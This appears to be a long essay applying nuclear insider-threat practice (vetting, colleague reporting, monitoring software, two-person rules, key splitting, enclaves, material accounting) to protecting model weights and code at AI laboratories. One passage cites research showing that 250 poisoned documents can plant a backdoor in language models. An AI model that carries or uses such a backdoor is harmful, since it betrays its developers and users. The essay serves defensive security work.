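The NRC estimates that the rule as a whole would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate it uses. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry. The estimate also covers guard forces and the storage of spent fuel, so it does not show what operators would save by watching their staff less.

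NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in an agency press release that the current rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. Edwin Lyman disagreed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), describing the objective of the proposed changes as "simply to save reactor owners money". He objects most to letting plants rely on local police instead of their own armed responders, and to a weaker standard for how much radiation an attack may release. He welcomes stricter protection for some fuels that a thief could use in a weapon. His criticism concerns armed attack more than insiders, so the changes to drug tests and staff reviews have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

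The public originally had until 27 July to comment, but the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), released on 17 July, extended the deadline. There appears to be no final rule yet, so the current requirements still apply. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC is also retiring its dedicated inspection procedure for fitness for duty, though it expects inspectors to keep sampling the subject.

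### Whether colleagues report what they see

Behavioral observation works only if people report what they notice. In *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), a report for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and coworkers in US government agencies reported little. Staff were willing to report clear security breaches but hesitated to report a colleague's drinking or debts, because they did not see how these related to security and did not want to ruin a career.

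That reluctance is reasonable, since most people in debt never steal anything. It is also a problem for the American proposal, which would drop repeat credit checks and rely partly on colleagues instead. Colleagues may not know about a person's debt, and it is one of the things they are least likely to report.

The study relied on interviews and discussion groups, so it shows what people said they would do, but real cases are consistent with its findings. Sharif Mobley's coworkers at American reactors, for example, apparently reported nothing. An employer will probably get more reports if it gives staff a short list of specific acts, such as borrowing a badge or asking for files unrelated to one's job, than if it tells them to report anything unusual, which leaves each employee to decide whether a colleague's bad mood counts.

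### Software that looks for insiders

Software can monitor at all hours and combine records that no single person sees all of. Baweja and colleagues sorted the possible uses of AI tools in nuclear security into six categories in a September 2025 review. An AI laboratory could use most of them.

| Category | What the software does | Possible use at an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and document verification | Compares faces and papers with trusted records | Much the same |
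| Trustworthiness | Flags problems in background records, or gives a person a risk score | Much the same, within privacy law |
| Behavior observation | Looks for unusual movement, access or computer activity | Watching access to weights and code |
| Impairment detection | Looks for signs of fatigue, alcohol or drugs | Little |
| Access control and patrolling | Checks people at doors and searches for banned items | Server rooms, and searches for recording devices |
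| Material accounting and control | Looks for odd transactions in records of nuclear material | Checking the list of copies of a model |

Developers have so little data on real insiders that they have to test their software on substitutes, and Baweja and colleagues warn that good results may not carry over to a working site. In one experiment, a program classified suspicious activity on a digital copy of a research reactor correctly 99 percent of the time. The review notes that even a program with a high success rate can fail when real insiders are very rare, because it may flag mostly honest people, as the screening of job applicants does.

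In their review, Baweja and colleagues are most skeptical of risk scores for individuals. Such a score can't be checked the way a program's report of a criminal conviction can, because there is no record of a person's true trustworthiness to compare it with. They suspect that this problem may be impossible to overcome, and they want people to make every decision about staff.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Ted Senator and colleagues, reports one of the more realistic tests. The test used records of about 5,500 employees at a large company, to which a separate team had added invented malicious acts. The software ranked "user-days", each of which was one person's activity on one day. At its best, its top 50 contained 65 times as many malicious user-days as a random 50 would have.

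That would help an investigator decide where to look first, but it would not justify accusing anyone. If one user-day in 10,000 were malicious, a 65-fold improvement would still leave more than 99 percent of the flagged days innocent. The malicious acts were also scenarios written by a team, and a real thief might be harder to detect.

### Watching staff at an AI laboratory

AI companies need fitness-for-duty rules less than any other part of the nuclear model. A tired engineer might give the wrong person access to a file, so limits on working hours could be sensible for the few people who administer the most sensitive systems. But a researcher who smokes cannabis at the weekend poses no obvious danger to model weights. California also restricts random drug tests in most jobs that don't affect safety. Help with debts or mental health is better to copy, because it costs little and doesn't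 require the company to accuse anyone.

Behavioral observation is more useful, especially for algorithmic secrets that someone can take away in memory. A colleague may notice that a researcher keeps asking about a project they don't work on, or is unusually vague about a trip abroad. Remote work makes this harder. A good test, from the NRC proposal, is whether a manager has enough contact with an employee to form "an informed and reasonable opinion" of their behavior. A manager who sees an employee only in a weekly video meeting would probably fail it. For staff who can copy the weights, the company could require regular days in the office or a separate yearly review.

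AI companies have plenty of data for automated monitoring, since their systems can record who opened a file, copied a repository or queried an internal chatbot. But they lack a stable idea of normal work. The IAEA recommends written procedures for recurring tasks partly because they make deviations easy to see, and it advises operators to give people access to a critical area only during their shifts. A technician who enters a uranium store at 3 a.m. without a work order is clearly out of place, but a researcher who logs in at that hour may be checking on an experiment, working from another time zone or trying to meet a deadline.

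Software that compares each person only with their own past can miss a slow theft, because it may learn to classify the theft as normal behavior. Ding uploaded Google's files for almost a year, long enough that such a program might have classified the uploads as routine. A company can reduce this problem by also comparing people with others in the same job, and by setting some fixed rules that don't adjust to anyone's habits. AI agents complicate monitoring further, since an agent working for an engineer may read thousands of files overnight. If agents have their own accounts, investigators can at least distinguish their activity from the engineer's.

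False alarms add up because the software checks everyone every day. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 employees who each work 250 days a year, and its software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary days. That would produce 750 false alarms a year, or three every working day, which a small team could investigate. If the errors fell at random, an honest employee would have a 22 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With an error rate of 1 percent, there would be 30 false alarms a day, and 92 percent of honest employees would trigger at least one in a year. In practice, the same few people, such as those who work at night, would be flagged repeatedly while others never were.

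The company will therefore do better to monitor a few valuable things closely than to look for strange behavior in general. Copying the weights of an unreleased model is rare and has few legitimate reasons, so an investigator can check each case. Programmers read source code all day, so only extreme cases are informative, such as someone downloading an entire repository shortly before resigning. Logs contain almost nothing about the ideas people carry in their heads, so the company has to rely on colleagues for those, which is another reason not to alienate them.

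### Critics and whistleblowers

An employee who plans to report wrongdoing can look much like a thief. Both may collect documents, work late, contact outsiders and be angry with management. The IAEA lists severe dissatisfaction at work as a possible motive for insiders, so a company that searches its staff's messages for signs of dissatisfaction will also find its critics, even if it doesn't intend to.

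A dispute at OpenAI shows how the two can become entangled. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher the company dismissed in April 2024, had warned its board that foreign spies could steal its secrets. He says managers told him the warning was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to it. The company accused him of leaking a document, which he says was a harmless draft he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but colleagues who hear of such a case may keep their own worries about security to themselves.

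Monitoring can also damage the loyalty that the IAEA hopes to build. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Daniel Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples of workers. It found a small increase in stress and no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Most of that monitoring was meant to make people work harder, so security monitoring may have different effects, particularly if staff understand the reason for it.

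The nuclear industry has faced this tension for decades. American law forbids reactor operators to punish employees who raise safety concerns, while the operators require staff to report on each other. Employees of AI companies have weaker protection. At companies that develop the most advanced models, a California law in force since January 2026 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An ordinary programmer has to rely on more general laws. The California law also requires the largest companies to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. A federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected crime. Neither law stops a company from reading an employee's messages before the employee makes a report.

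A company can close some of that gap with its own rules. The IAEA recommends a written computer-use policy that sets out what monitoring staff can expect. Baweja and colleagues recommend strict limits on what the employer collects, with independent oversight to prevent harassment or retribution. An AI laboratory could apply these recommendations as follows.

- The software watches access to weights, code and restricted documents. It does not score people's opinions or moods.
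- Investigators need a specific event, such as an unexplained copy of a file, before they read anyone's messages. Someone outside the employee's chain of command must approve the search.
- Messages to regulators, lawyers, unions and the internal complaints channel are off limits, unless a court orders otherwise.
- The system keeps a permanent record of every search, and an outside auditor checks whether investigators single out critics or people of one nationality.
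- The employee hears what triggered the alarm and can explain it before the company takes lasting action. If the company must suspend access at once, it keeps paying the person.

The record of searches also protects against misuse by the investigators, who are insiders with unusually wide access. It would include a search like the one Robert Hanssen made for his own name.

A thief could use a protected channel to smuggle out files and claim to be a whistleblower. The company can limit this risk by letting the channel carry text and ordinary documents but not files the size of a model. Someone who wants to report a dangerous model can describe it and say where the evidence is, and a regulator can then demand the rest from the company.

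## Dividing access and the two-person rule

Vetting and observation work only if somebody judges a colleague correctly. An operator can also arrange the work so that one dishonest employee can't do much harm alone, even if everyone trusts them. Smirnov's colleagues at the Luch institute trusted him, and he stole uranium while they were out smoking. A rule against being alone with the material would have obstructed him every time.

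### Limits on what one person can reach

The IAEA recommends several ways to limit an insider's opportunities. They overlap, but each closes a different gap.

- Need to know limits information. A senior manager with a spotless record still can't read the transport schedule unless the job requires it.
- Least privilege limits computer accounts. A clerk who only has to read the inventory gets an account that can't alter it.
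- Separation of duties splits a task between people, so that nobody can complete it alone.
- Compartmentalization is the wider practice of dividing a site's areas, duties, time and information, so that one insider is unlikely to have enough of each for a malicious act.
- Escorting puts a companion beside someone who has no right to be in an area alone.

Need-to-know and least-privilege rules would not have stopped Smirnov, because his job included both weighing the uranium and recording it. A separate bookkeeper might still have missed thefts that stayed within the permitted loss, but Smirnov could not have been sure of that.

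The table gives an example of each kind of compartmentalization.

| What the operator divides | At a nuclear plant | At an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | No single badge opens every room a saboteur would need | Technicians who can enter the server hall can't log in to the machines |
| Duties | One person releases material from the vault and another records it | The engineer who asks for a copy of the weights can't approve the request |
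| Time | A badge opens a critical area only during its holder's shifts | Permission to copy a file expires after a few hours |
| Information | Alarm plans and the location of material are in separate files with separate lists of readers | Different teams hold the training code and the recipe for the training data |

These divisions make theft harder but not impossible. They force an insider to do something outside their normal job, such as asking for another team's file, which gives other people a chance to notice.

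The divisions also need upkeep, because people collect permissions as they move between projects and rarely complain about having too much access. The IAEA therefore advises operators to keep a written process for revoking access as well as granting it, and to review the rules whenever the work in an area changes. It also advises them to record who reads sensitive information and when, and to protect that record from alteration.

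A written procedure should specify who may remove nuclear material from the vault, when, and how each removal is authorized and recorded. If operations staff approve a schedule each day or week, an unscheduled removal is easy to spot. An AI laboratory could use almost the same procedure for copies of model weights.

### Escorts and pairs

Escorts are for people whose trustworthiness nobody has assessed, or whose duties don't call for an assessment, such as builders, temporary repair staff and visitors. The escort must have unescorted access and must know which areas, systems and tasks the person's job covers, because an escort who can't tell a repair from sabotage adds little protection. The rule also fails if people ignore it, as they often did at Almelo.

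Under the two-person rule, two people with authorized access watch each other, whereas an escort watches someone with fewer access rights. The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in an inner area, the part of a site with the most attractive material. Operators can provide it through the two-person rule, cameras or managers. An operator who chooses the two-person rule should meet five conditions.

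1. Both people have an unobstructed view of each other and of the material.
2. Both have the training and technical skill to recognize an unauthorized act or an incorrect procedure.
3. Either can raise the alarm in time for others to prevent a theft.
4. Managers rotate the pairs whenever possible, because old friends become complacent.
5. Staff report attempts to defeat the rule, and the operator investigates them.

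*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a review for Sandia National Laboratories of how different industries use the method, reports that some nuclear weapons programs adopted the second condition late. A 1979 report for a US Navy weapons center mentions a two-man rule but does not require each person to understand what the other is doing. The US Air Force now requires this in areas it marks as "no-lone zones", where it admits only people who know the task and can quickly detect a wrong or unlawful act.

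European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times after a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out in 2015 and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. In practice, a flight attendant stood in whenever a pilot left. Many pilots objected that the attendant might not know how to fly, might have passed a weaker background check, and would now have a routine reason to enter the cockpit. In late 2016 the regulator proposed leaving the decision to each airline. The pilots had a good point, because a second person who can't recognize a malicious act adds more insider risk than protection.

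### How likely a corrupt pair is

If 1 employee in 1,000 is corrupt and a site assigns pairs at random, the chance that both members of a pair are corrupt is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The two-person rule protects this well only if a corrupt insider has to accept the partner the roster assigns.

An insider who can choose a partner will look for an accomplice. If each of 199 colleagues has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.999^199, or about 18 percent. Being free to search therefore improves the insider's chances about 180-fold over a randomly assigned partner. Searching is dangerous because any honest colleague the insider approaches may report it, but a foreign intelligence service that has already recruited two people at the site can introduce them to each other.

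Rotation makes it harder for accomplices to work together repeatedly. If the site draws new pairs at random for each of 250 shifts a year, any two employees will work together about 1.26 times a year on average. Hobbs and Moran estimate that Smirnov stole uranium at least 25 times. If he had needed the same accomplice for each theft, 25 thefts would have taken about 20 years under this system.

Rotation is weaker against accomplices who need only one shift together. Two accomplices at this site would have a 72 percent chance of being paired at least once within a year. If pairs were permanent, the chance that they were partners would be only 0.5 percent, but if they were, they would work every shift together. An operator worried about abrupt theft should therefore draw the pairs shortly before each shift and forbid swaps. Whoever writes the roster also needs supervision, because that person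 can pair two accomplices.

The one-in-a-million figure also depends on partners being corrupt independently of each other. But friends may share a grievance, and a recruiter may approach several members of the same team. The group that tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in Russia in 1998, for example, did not come together at random. If a corrupt employee's partner had a 1 in 20 chance of being corrupt too, both people would be corrupt in 1 in 20,000 pairs, fifty times the original estimate.

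Criminals can also force two honest people to cooperate. In 1983 an employee of the security company Brink's-Mat told a gang which two guards each held part of the combination to a vault near Heathrow Airport. The guards gave in after the robbers poured flammable liquid over them, and the robbers took gold worth £26 million. Pedersen compares this with the kidnappings that enabled the Northern Irish bank robbery of 2004. The names of the people who hold the keys are therefore sensitive too.

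A much more common failure is a partner who isn't paying attention. In the imaginary site, about one pairing in 500 contains exactly one corrupt person. If the honest partner misses the malicious act one time in ten, a thief has an opportunity in about one pairing in 5,000, which is 200 times as common as a pairing of two corrupt people. The operator would gain more from alert and competent partners than from looking for conspiracies.

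The IAEA gives no estimate of its own. It warns that collusion is hard to evaluate because insiders with different access, authority and knowledge can combine in so many ways. It suggests testing the measures that hinder collusion instead.

### When more guards may mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned of three ways that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

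- Common-mode error: one cause defeats several protections at once. For example, an extra guard may be working for the attackers and disable the defences that the others rely on.
- Social shirking: each guard makes less effort because the others are there.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take greater risks.

Matthew Bunn, who later wrote the guide to worst practices with Sagan, replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that managers shouldn't treat guards as independent backups, but showed that the result depends heavily on how much shirking is assumed. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried smaller reductions, multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added.

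The force succeeds if at least one guard does. If each guard succeeds with probability e and the n guards otherwise act independently, the force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. The table gives the results for the three assumptions.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
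| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the subtractive version implausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are worth nothing. He also described ways that adding guards could improve security. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so reinforcements could make each of them more effective. A very small force may also have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks.

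Only the first two rows matter for a two-person rule, and the second person helps under every assumption. Without shirking, the pair would be 94 percent effective, 19 points better than one person. Sagan's example cuts that gain to 9 points. The pair would do worse than one person only if having a partner reduced each one's effectiveness from 75 percent to below 50. That could happen if each of them signs whatever the other has already signed.

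In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one on common-mode error. A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions, but not how strong it is at a real plant. Bunn noted that no public data could settle that question.

He suggested collecting data from mock attacks, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk. His evidence came from interviews with guards at American power reactors after 2001, which suggested that some plants had met the demand for extra security with long overtime, hurried background checks and low pay. An AI company that suddenly needed dozens of approvers could make the same mistakes.

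### Snowden and the limits of escorting

The IAEA warns that escorts may limit access to nuclear material but do not sufficiently protect computer and network systems, which also need information security measures. Its example is a vendor who has access to sensitive systems while working on site and would like to keep a remote connection afterwards.

An escort can see a technician pick up a can of uranium, but could watch a technician type for an hour without realizing that one line scheduled files to be sent out at midnight. Escorts also cannot accompany people who log in from home.

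Edward Snowden is the best-known insider with this kind of access. In 2013 he was a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii, employed by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He copied thousands of secret documents and gave journalists files that revealed the agency's surveillance programs. Administrators may have to move and back up files that they have no need to read, so their permissions extend across compartments that restrict everyone else.

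That June, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators (The Washington Times, 2013). He also admitted that no red flags had gone up during the theft, according to Rappler.

The NSA's main response was a "two-man rule". An administrator could open or move key information only with another administrator present, and only a team of two could unlock a server room. Alexander said the change would take time because there were some 15,000 sites to fix. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, recalled a precedent in the case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union. The Daily Dot pointed out that two conspirators could get around the new rule.

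The two-person sign-off that AI Frontiers described in 2025 is a weaker safeguard than a colleague in the room who can see everything the administrator does, because the approver sees only the request.

A two-person rule also gives little protection if one person can supply both approvals. In a 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said that a colleague of Snowden's had typed his own password on Snowden's computer, unaware that Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving each approver a physical security key and requiring them to use it on their own machine.

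Alexander also planned to cut around 90 percent of the administrators' posts and automate the work, as ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported. Cutting the number from 1,000 to 100 would reduce the possible pairs of conspirators from 499,500 to 4,950, and most of the work would no longer need watching. But whoever writes the automation scripts gains much of the power the departed administrators had, so a second person needs to review those scripts.

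In 2016, three years after a disastrous leak, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not consistently secured its server racks or effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges. The agency had a large budget and a strong motive to carry out its own rules, but was still struggling to do so. An AI company should expect the same difficulty and begin with a small number of systems.

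### Approving access to model weights

Some laboratories already require more than one person to approve access to weights. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that access to storage containing model weights needed approval from multiple people, and that permissions expired after a set time. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they included two-person authorization for access to weights. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they may have changed their controls since. The descriptions don't include how often approvers refuse requests, which would be a good sign of whether approvers read them.

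A useful approval procedure for exporting weights, meaning copying them out of their protected storage, could work as follows.

1. An engineer names the files, the destination, the reason and the time needed.
2. The system picks an approver at random from a qualified group outside the engineer's team.
3. The approver checks that the destination is a known machine and that the stated project needs the files.
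4. The system, not the engineer, makes the copy and sends it only to that destination.
5. The permission expires, and the system keeps a record that neither person can alter.

The random choice in the second step makes it harder for the insider to seek out a friendly approver. Rotation helps less here than in a uranium store, because someone who steals weights may need only one successful copy. The fourth step matters more, because if the engineer receives general permission to read the files, the second person has approved a purpose but can't control what the engineer does next.

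The laboratory must also avoid relying on a single person. In 2008 Terry Childs, the only administrator with the passwords to San Francisco's city network, locked everyone else out. He refused to hand over the passwords even after his arrest, though he eventually gave them to the mayor. A laboratory therefore needs to give several people access to the weights and require at least two of them to unlock the weights together.

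Cryptography can enforce a two-person rule. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and k − 1 reveal nothing. With k = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds one point on the line. Two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height.

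A laboratory could encrypt its weights and split the key among ten people in this way. Ten people form 45 pairs, so at the corruption rate used above, the chance that at least two of them are corrupt is about 45 in a million. Requiring three shares would lower that chance but make an urgent repair at night harder to arrange.

### Enclaves and restricted interfaces

Splitting the key protects stored weights, but they have to be decrypted for the model to run. An administrator who controls the machine might then copy them from its memory. A secure enclave is meant to prevent this.

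In confidential computing, one kind of enclave, the processor keeps data encrypted in the parts of memory an administrator can reach and produces a signed measurement of the program it has loaded. A separate key service releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches a program that two people have approved, so the administrator can restart the machine but can't read the weights.

The technology cannot yet stop every insider. An essay published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for government-funded research on confidential computing for AI systems and on hardware that resists attacks by people with legitimate physical access. Until such hardware exists, locked server halls and two-person teams remain useful.

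An enclave can also be an isolated room or network. American agencies handle highly classified material in rooms where they ban phones, cameras and fitness trackers. Such a room would be an extreme setting for ordinary research, but it might suit the few people who have to inspect the weights directly.

A simpler option for most staff is a restricted interface, a program that runs the model for them and returns only its answers. Staff who study the model's internals may also need measurements from inside it, which the interface can supply in limited amounts.

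IFP recommends hardening every interface to the weights, including those used by insiders, with limits on how fast data can flow and isolated networks for the most flexible kinds of access. IFP does not claim that laboratories already follow these recommendations.

This is least privilege applied to models, and it probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any measure in the scheme. Most of the staff lose the opportunity to copy the weights, so the company needs fewer approvals and has fewer people to vet strictly. But it does not stop someone from misusing an unrestricted model through the interface. It also does not completely protect the model's abilities, because a thief who collected enough of its answers could use them to train a partial imitation.

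### Reading code and changing it

Laboratory staff rarely copy weights but constantly read code, and this difference matters for approvals as well as for monitoring. If a laboratory exported weights 20 times a month and each review took half an hour, the reviews would require ten hours of work a month.

Suppose 1,000 programmers each open 50 code files a day and need approval for every one. At one minute per request, the approvals would take 833 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 100 people. Almost all the requests would be legitimate, so the approvers would soon approve them without checking.

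Changes to code are much less frequent and easier to judge. Many software companies require a second programmer to review each change before it takes effect. Google has described an internal system that checks whether someone has properly reviewed and authorized software before it runs in the company's data centers. Code review is a two-person rule against sabotage, but it does not stop the author or the reviewer from copying the code.

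The reviewer must also do some independent work. Pedersen describes an experimental system called ISE-T, in which two administrators separately make the same change, each on a copy of the system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. Volunteers tried to hide back doors (secret ways into the system), and ISE-T detected all of them because no two volunteers had built the same one. Two colluding administrators could defeat this check by agreeing on a back door in advance. The method also doubles the labor, so a laboratory might reserve it for changes to the systems that grant access to weights.

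AI tools make it harder to tell who counts as the second person. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. If an engineer tells an AI agent what to write and then approves the result, only one person has been involved. The laboratory should require approval from someone who neither wrote the code nor instructed the agent.

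Training data is harder to review than code. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a back door in models of very different sizes. No reviewer could find 250 documents by reading through billions. Separation of duties still helps, because it stops the person who supplies a batch of data from also approving its source and changing the filters that check it.

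### What compartments cost

No laboratory appears to have published a measurement of how much compartments slow its research. One account of how they work in practice comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted knowledge of some projects to groups it called tents. In shared parts of the office, staff had to check that their listeners were in the same tent before discussing the model later released as o1. One person told the newspaper that the system was all or nothing at first, but that OpenAI later got better at telling people only what they needed to know. A tent protects algorithmic secrets better than any approval system can, because it limits who learns them.

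Older evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that a team of young technicians at Los Alamos had solved three calculation problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They had more practice by then, so secrecy can't account for the whole difference, but Feynman thought they invented better methods because they understood the purpose.

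He also described a visit to the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, where workers who did not know how a chain reaction starts were storing uranium dangerously. Keeping this from them had made an accident more likely.

Safety staff at an AI laboratory could be in a similar position. If a model behaves well in a test, they may need to see the training data to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions. Researchers without access to the details of a new training method can't check a claim that it is harmless, and managers who want to avoid an awkward finding could use need-to-know rules as an excuse to deny that access. Dividing the work further also leaves fewer people able to notice when two decisions that are each reasonable alone are dangerous together.

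The IAEA advises that where a protective measure conflicts with safety, the operator should choose the solution with the lowest overall risk to workers and the public, while keeping security sufficient. An AI laboratory could apply this by giving a small safety group the right to read across all compartments. Its members would work inside the enclave, where they could inspect code, data and test results but would need a second person's approval to take anything out. This access would make them among the most dangerous insiders in the company, so they would need strict vetting. The laboratory should also let them appeal to someone outside the project if its managers refuse them access.

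## Detecting a theft and testing the defences

An insider who passes vetting, keeps the trust of colleagues and gets around the divisions of access may still leave a trace when they act, and nuclear operators try to notice it in time to stop them. A fence alarm works against outsiders because they have no reason to cross the fence, but insiders are allowed through the gate. The IAEA therefore advises operators to compare signals from several kinds of detection, such as an odd entry in a log and a small error in the accounts.

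### From the vault to the exit

The operator's systems should log every entry to sensitive rooms and computers, as well as every failed attempt. The log might show an unscheduled visit to the vault, or a valid badge whose holder failed the fingerprint check. Tracking systems also record where people went and how long they stayed, and can reveal several people leaving on one badge. The IAEA also wants operators to review requests for access, including those they refused, since an insider may use them to find out what is possible before trying anything.

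Inside the sensitive areas, the operator relies on cameras, colleagues and seals. A guard who watches live footage may stop a theft, whereas a recording only helps to reconstruct it. A seal is meant to show whether somebody has opened a container since the last check, but an intact seal doesn't prove that nobody has. In the tests that Bunn and Sagan cite, researchers quickly defeated all 120 types of seal.

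Guards should search people, packages and vehicles leaving the inner area, and use radiation detectors to look for nuclear material. The IAEA recommends placing metal detectors beside the radiation detectors because a thief could use metal shielding to block the radiation. Searches should continue during evacuations, including drills, since a thief could leave with the crowd. Guards also search people on the way in for tools, shielding, phones and anything else on the site's list of prohibited items.

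An insider may carry a harmless item to test how sensitive the detectors are and how the guards react, as Rodney Wilkinson did with his bottles at Koeberg. The IAEA therefore advises operators to investigate repeated finds instead of just confiscating the items.

Operations staff are usually the first to look into an irregularity, and they call security if they suspect malice. The IAEA tells operators to assume that someone involved in the response could be the adversary. That person might report a false emergency to draw colleagues away from a theft. So whoever keeps a record shouldn't be the only person to investigate a discrepancy in it.

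### How material accounting finds a loss

Material accounting can reveal a theft that nobody saw. The operator measures the material in an area at the start and end of a period and compares the change with the records of what went in and out.

Inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the month with 200 kg of uranium, receives 60 kg, ships 55 kg and ends with 202 kg. According to the records, it should have 205 kg, so the inventory difference is 3 kg. This might be a theft, but it might also be material stuck in the pipes, a mistake in the records or an error in a measurement. No scale or sampling method is exact, so an area that processes a lot of material will rarely balance perfectly.

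The operator therefore needs a threshold. If the combined measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kg, a difference of more than 3 kg will occur about once in 740 months when nothing has been stolen. The table shows how well a 3 kg threshold would reveal thefts of various sizes.

| Amount stolen in the month | Chance that the difference exceeds 3 kg |
|---|---|
| 1 kg | 2% |
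| 2 kg | 16% |
| 3 kg | 50% |
| 5 kg | 98% |

If a thief takes 1 kg a month for a year and the operator judges each month separately, the chance of an alarm during the year is 24 percent. If the operator also adds up the twelve monthly differences, the thefts accumulate while the random errors partly cancel out. The chance then rises to 68 percent, assuming independent errors and an equally strict threshold for the yearly total. A scale that always reads slightly high or low would weaken this test because its errors don't cancel, which is one reason to calibrate instruments regularly.

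Accounts may not reveal a theft if the thief keeps them or if nobody checks them against the stock. Smirnov did the accounting for the uranium he was stealing, and nobody had taken an inventory of the store at Chelyabinsk-70 to compare with its books. Software can also search for unusual transactions, and Baweja and colleagues mention training it on artificial records.

### One large theft or many small ones

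An abrupt theft gives the operator one chance to notice a large loss, while a protracted theft gives many chances to notice small ones. In a protracted theft, the insider may take each portion home or hide the portions on site and carry them all out together. Hiding them means passing the exit only once, but it increases the risk that an inventory or a search will find the material before it leaves. The IAEA asks operators to consider both methods.

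Repetition can help the operator considerably. Suppose each removal has a 5 percent chance of detection and the chances are independent. Over 20 removals, the chance of at least one detection is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

After ten removals, the chance that the theft has been detected is only 40 percent, and half the material is already gone. The IAEA stresses that the operator has to detect a protracted theft before the insider accumulates the amount they are after, so detecting it later may be of little use.

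If each portion is too small for the detector or the accounts to register, the chance of detection per removal is close to zero, and 20 removals hardly increase it. The formula also fails if the same weakness lets the thief through every time. An exit detector might always catch one way of hiding material, which 5 percent of thieves use, and always miss the rest. It would also detect 5 percent of removals on average, but 95 percent of thieves could repeat their method indefinitely. A second detector that works on a different principle would help more than a second copy of the first, as the case of the Los Alamos technician with the contaminated gold shows.

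### Working through a scenario

The IAEA recommends that operators test their measures on imagined crimes. The method works as follows.

1. Identify the types of insider at the site and list the targets in order of priority.
2. Pair an insider with a target, and write down every action this person would need to take and where.
3. List the measures the insider would encounter, and how their access, authority or knowledge might help defeat them.
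4. Estimate the chance of detection and whether the response would come in time.
5. Compare the result with the required standard, which usually comes from the regulator. If the site falls short, improve the measures and repeat the evaluation.

The example below, with invented figures, concerns a storekeeper who wants to take one container home.

| Action | What might reveal it | Chance of detection | Early enough to stop the theft? |
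|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vault without a scheduled job | A supervisor reads the log the next morning | 60% | No |
| Carry the container down a corridor | A guard watches live footage | 20% | Yes |
| Leave the building | Radiation and metal detectors | 70% | Yes |
| Falsify the stock record | The monthly inventory | 90% | No |

If the chances are independent, the operator has a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1) of eventually detecting the theft. But only the guard and the exit detectors can stop it, and together they do so 76 percent of the time. If the vault triggered an alarm immediately, with the same 60 percent chance of detection, the operator would stop the theft about 90 percent of the time. The alarm adds no new information, since the supervisor would have read the same entry the next day.

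Scenarios for insiders are harder to write than those for burglars, because an insider can spread the steps over months and take them in almost any order. The IAEA therefore warns that a path or timeline may not apply. It also advises operators to fix some weaknesses that would do no serious harm by themselves, such as an exit detector whose alarm level an employee can easily change.

Performance tests can replace some of the guesses with measurements. For example, a tester might carry a harmless radioactive sample through the exit without warning the guards. Even if the guards detect all of 20 such attempts, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is at least 99 percent, with the same confidence, would require 299 detections in 299 attempts.

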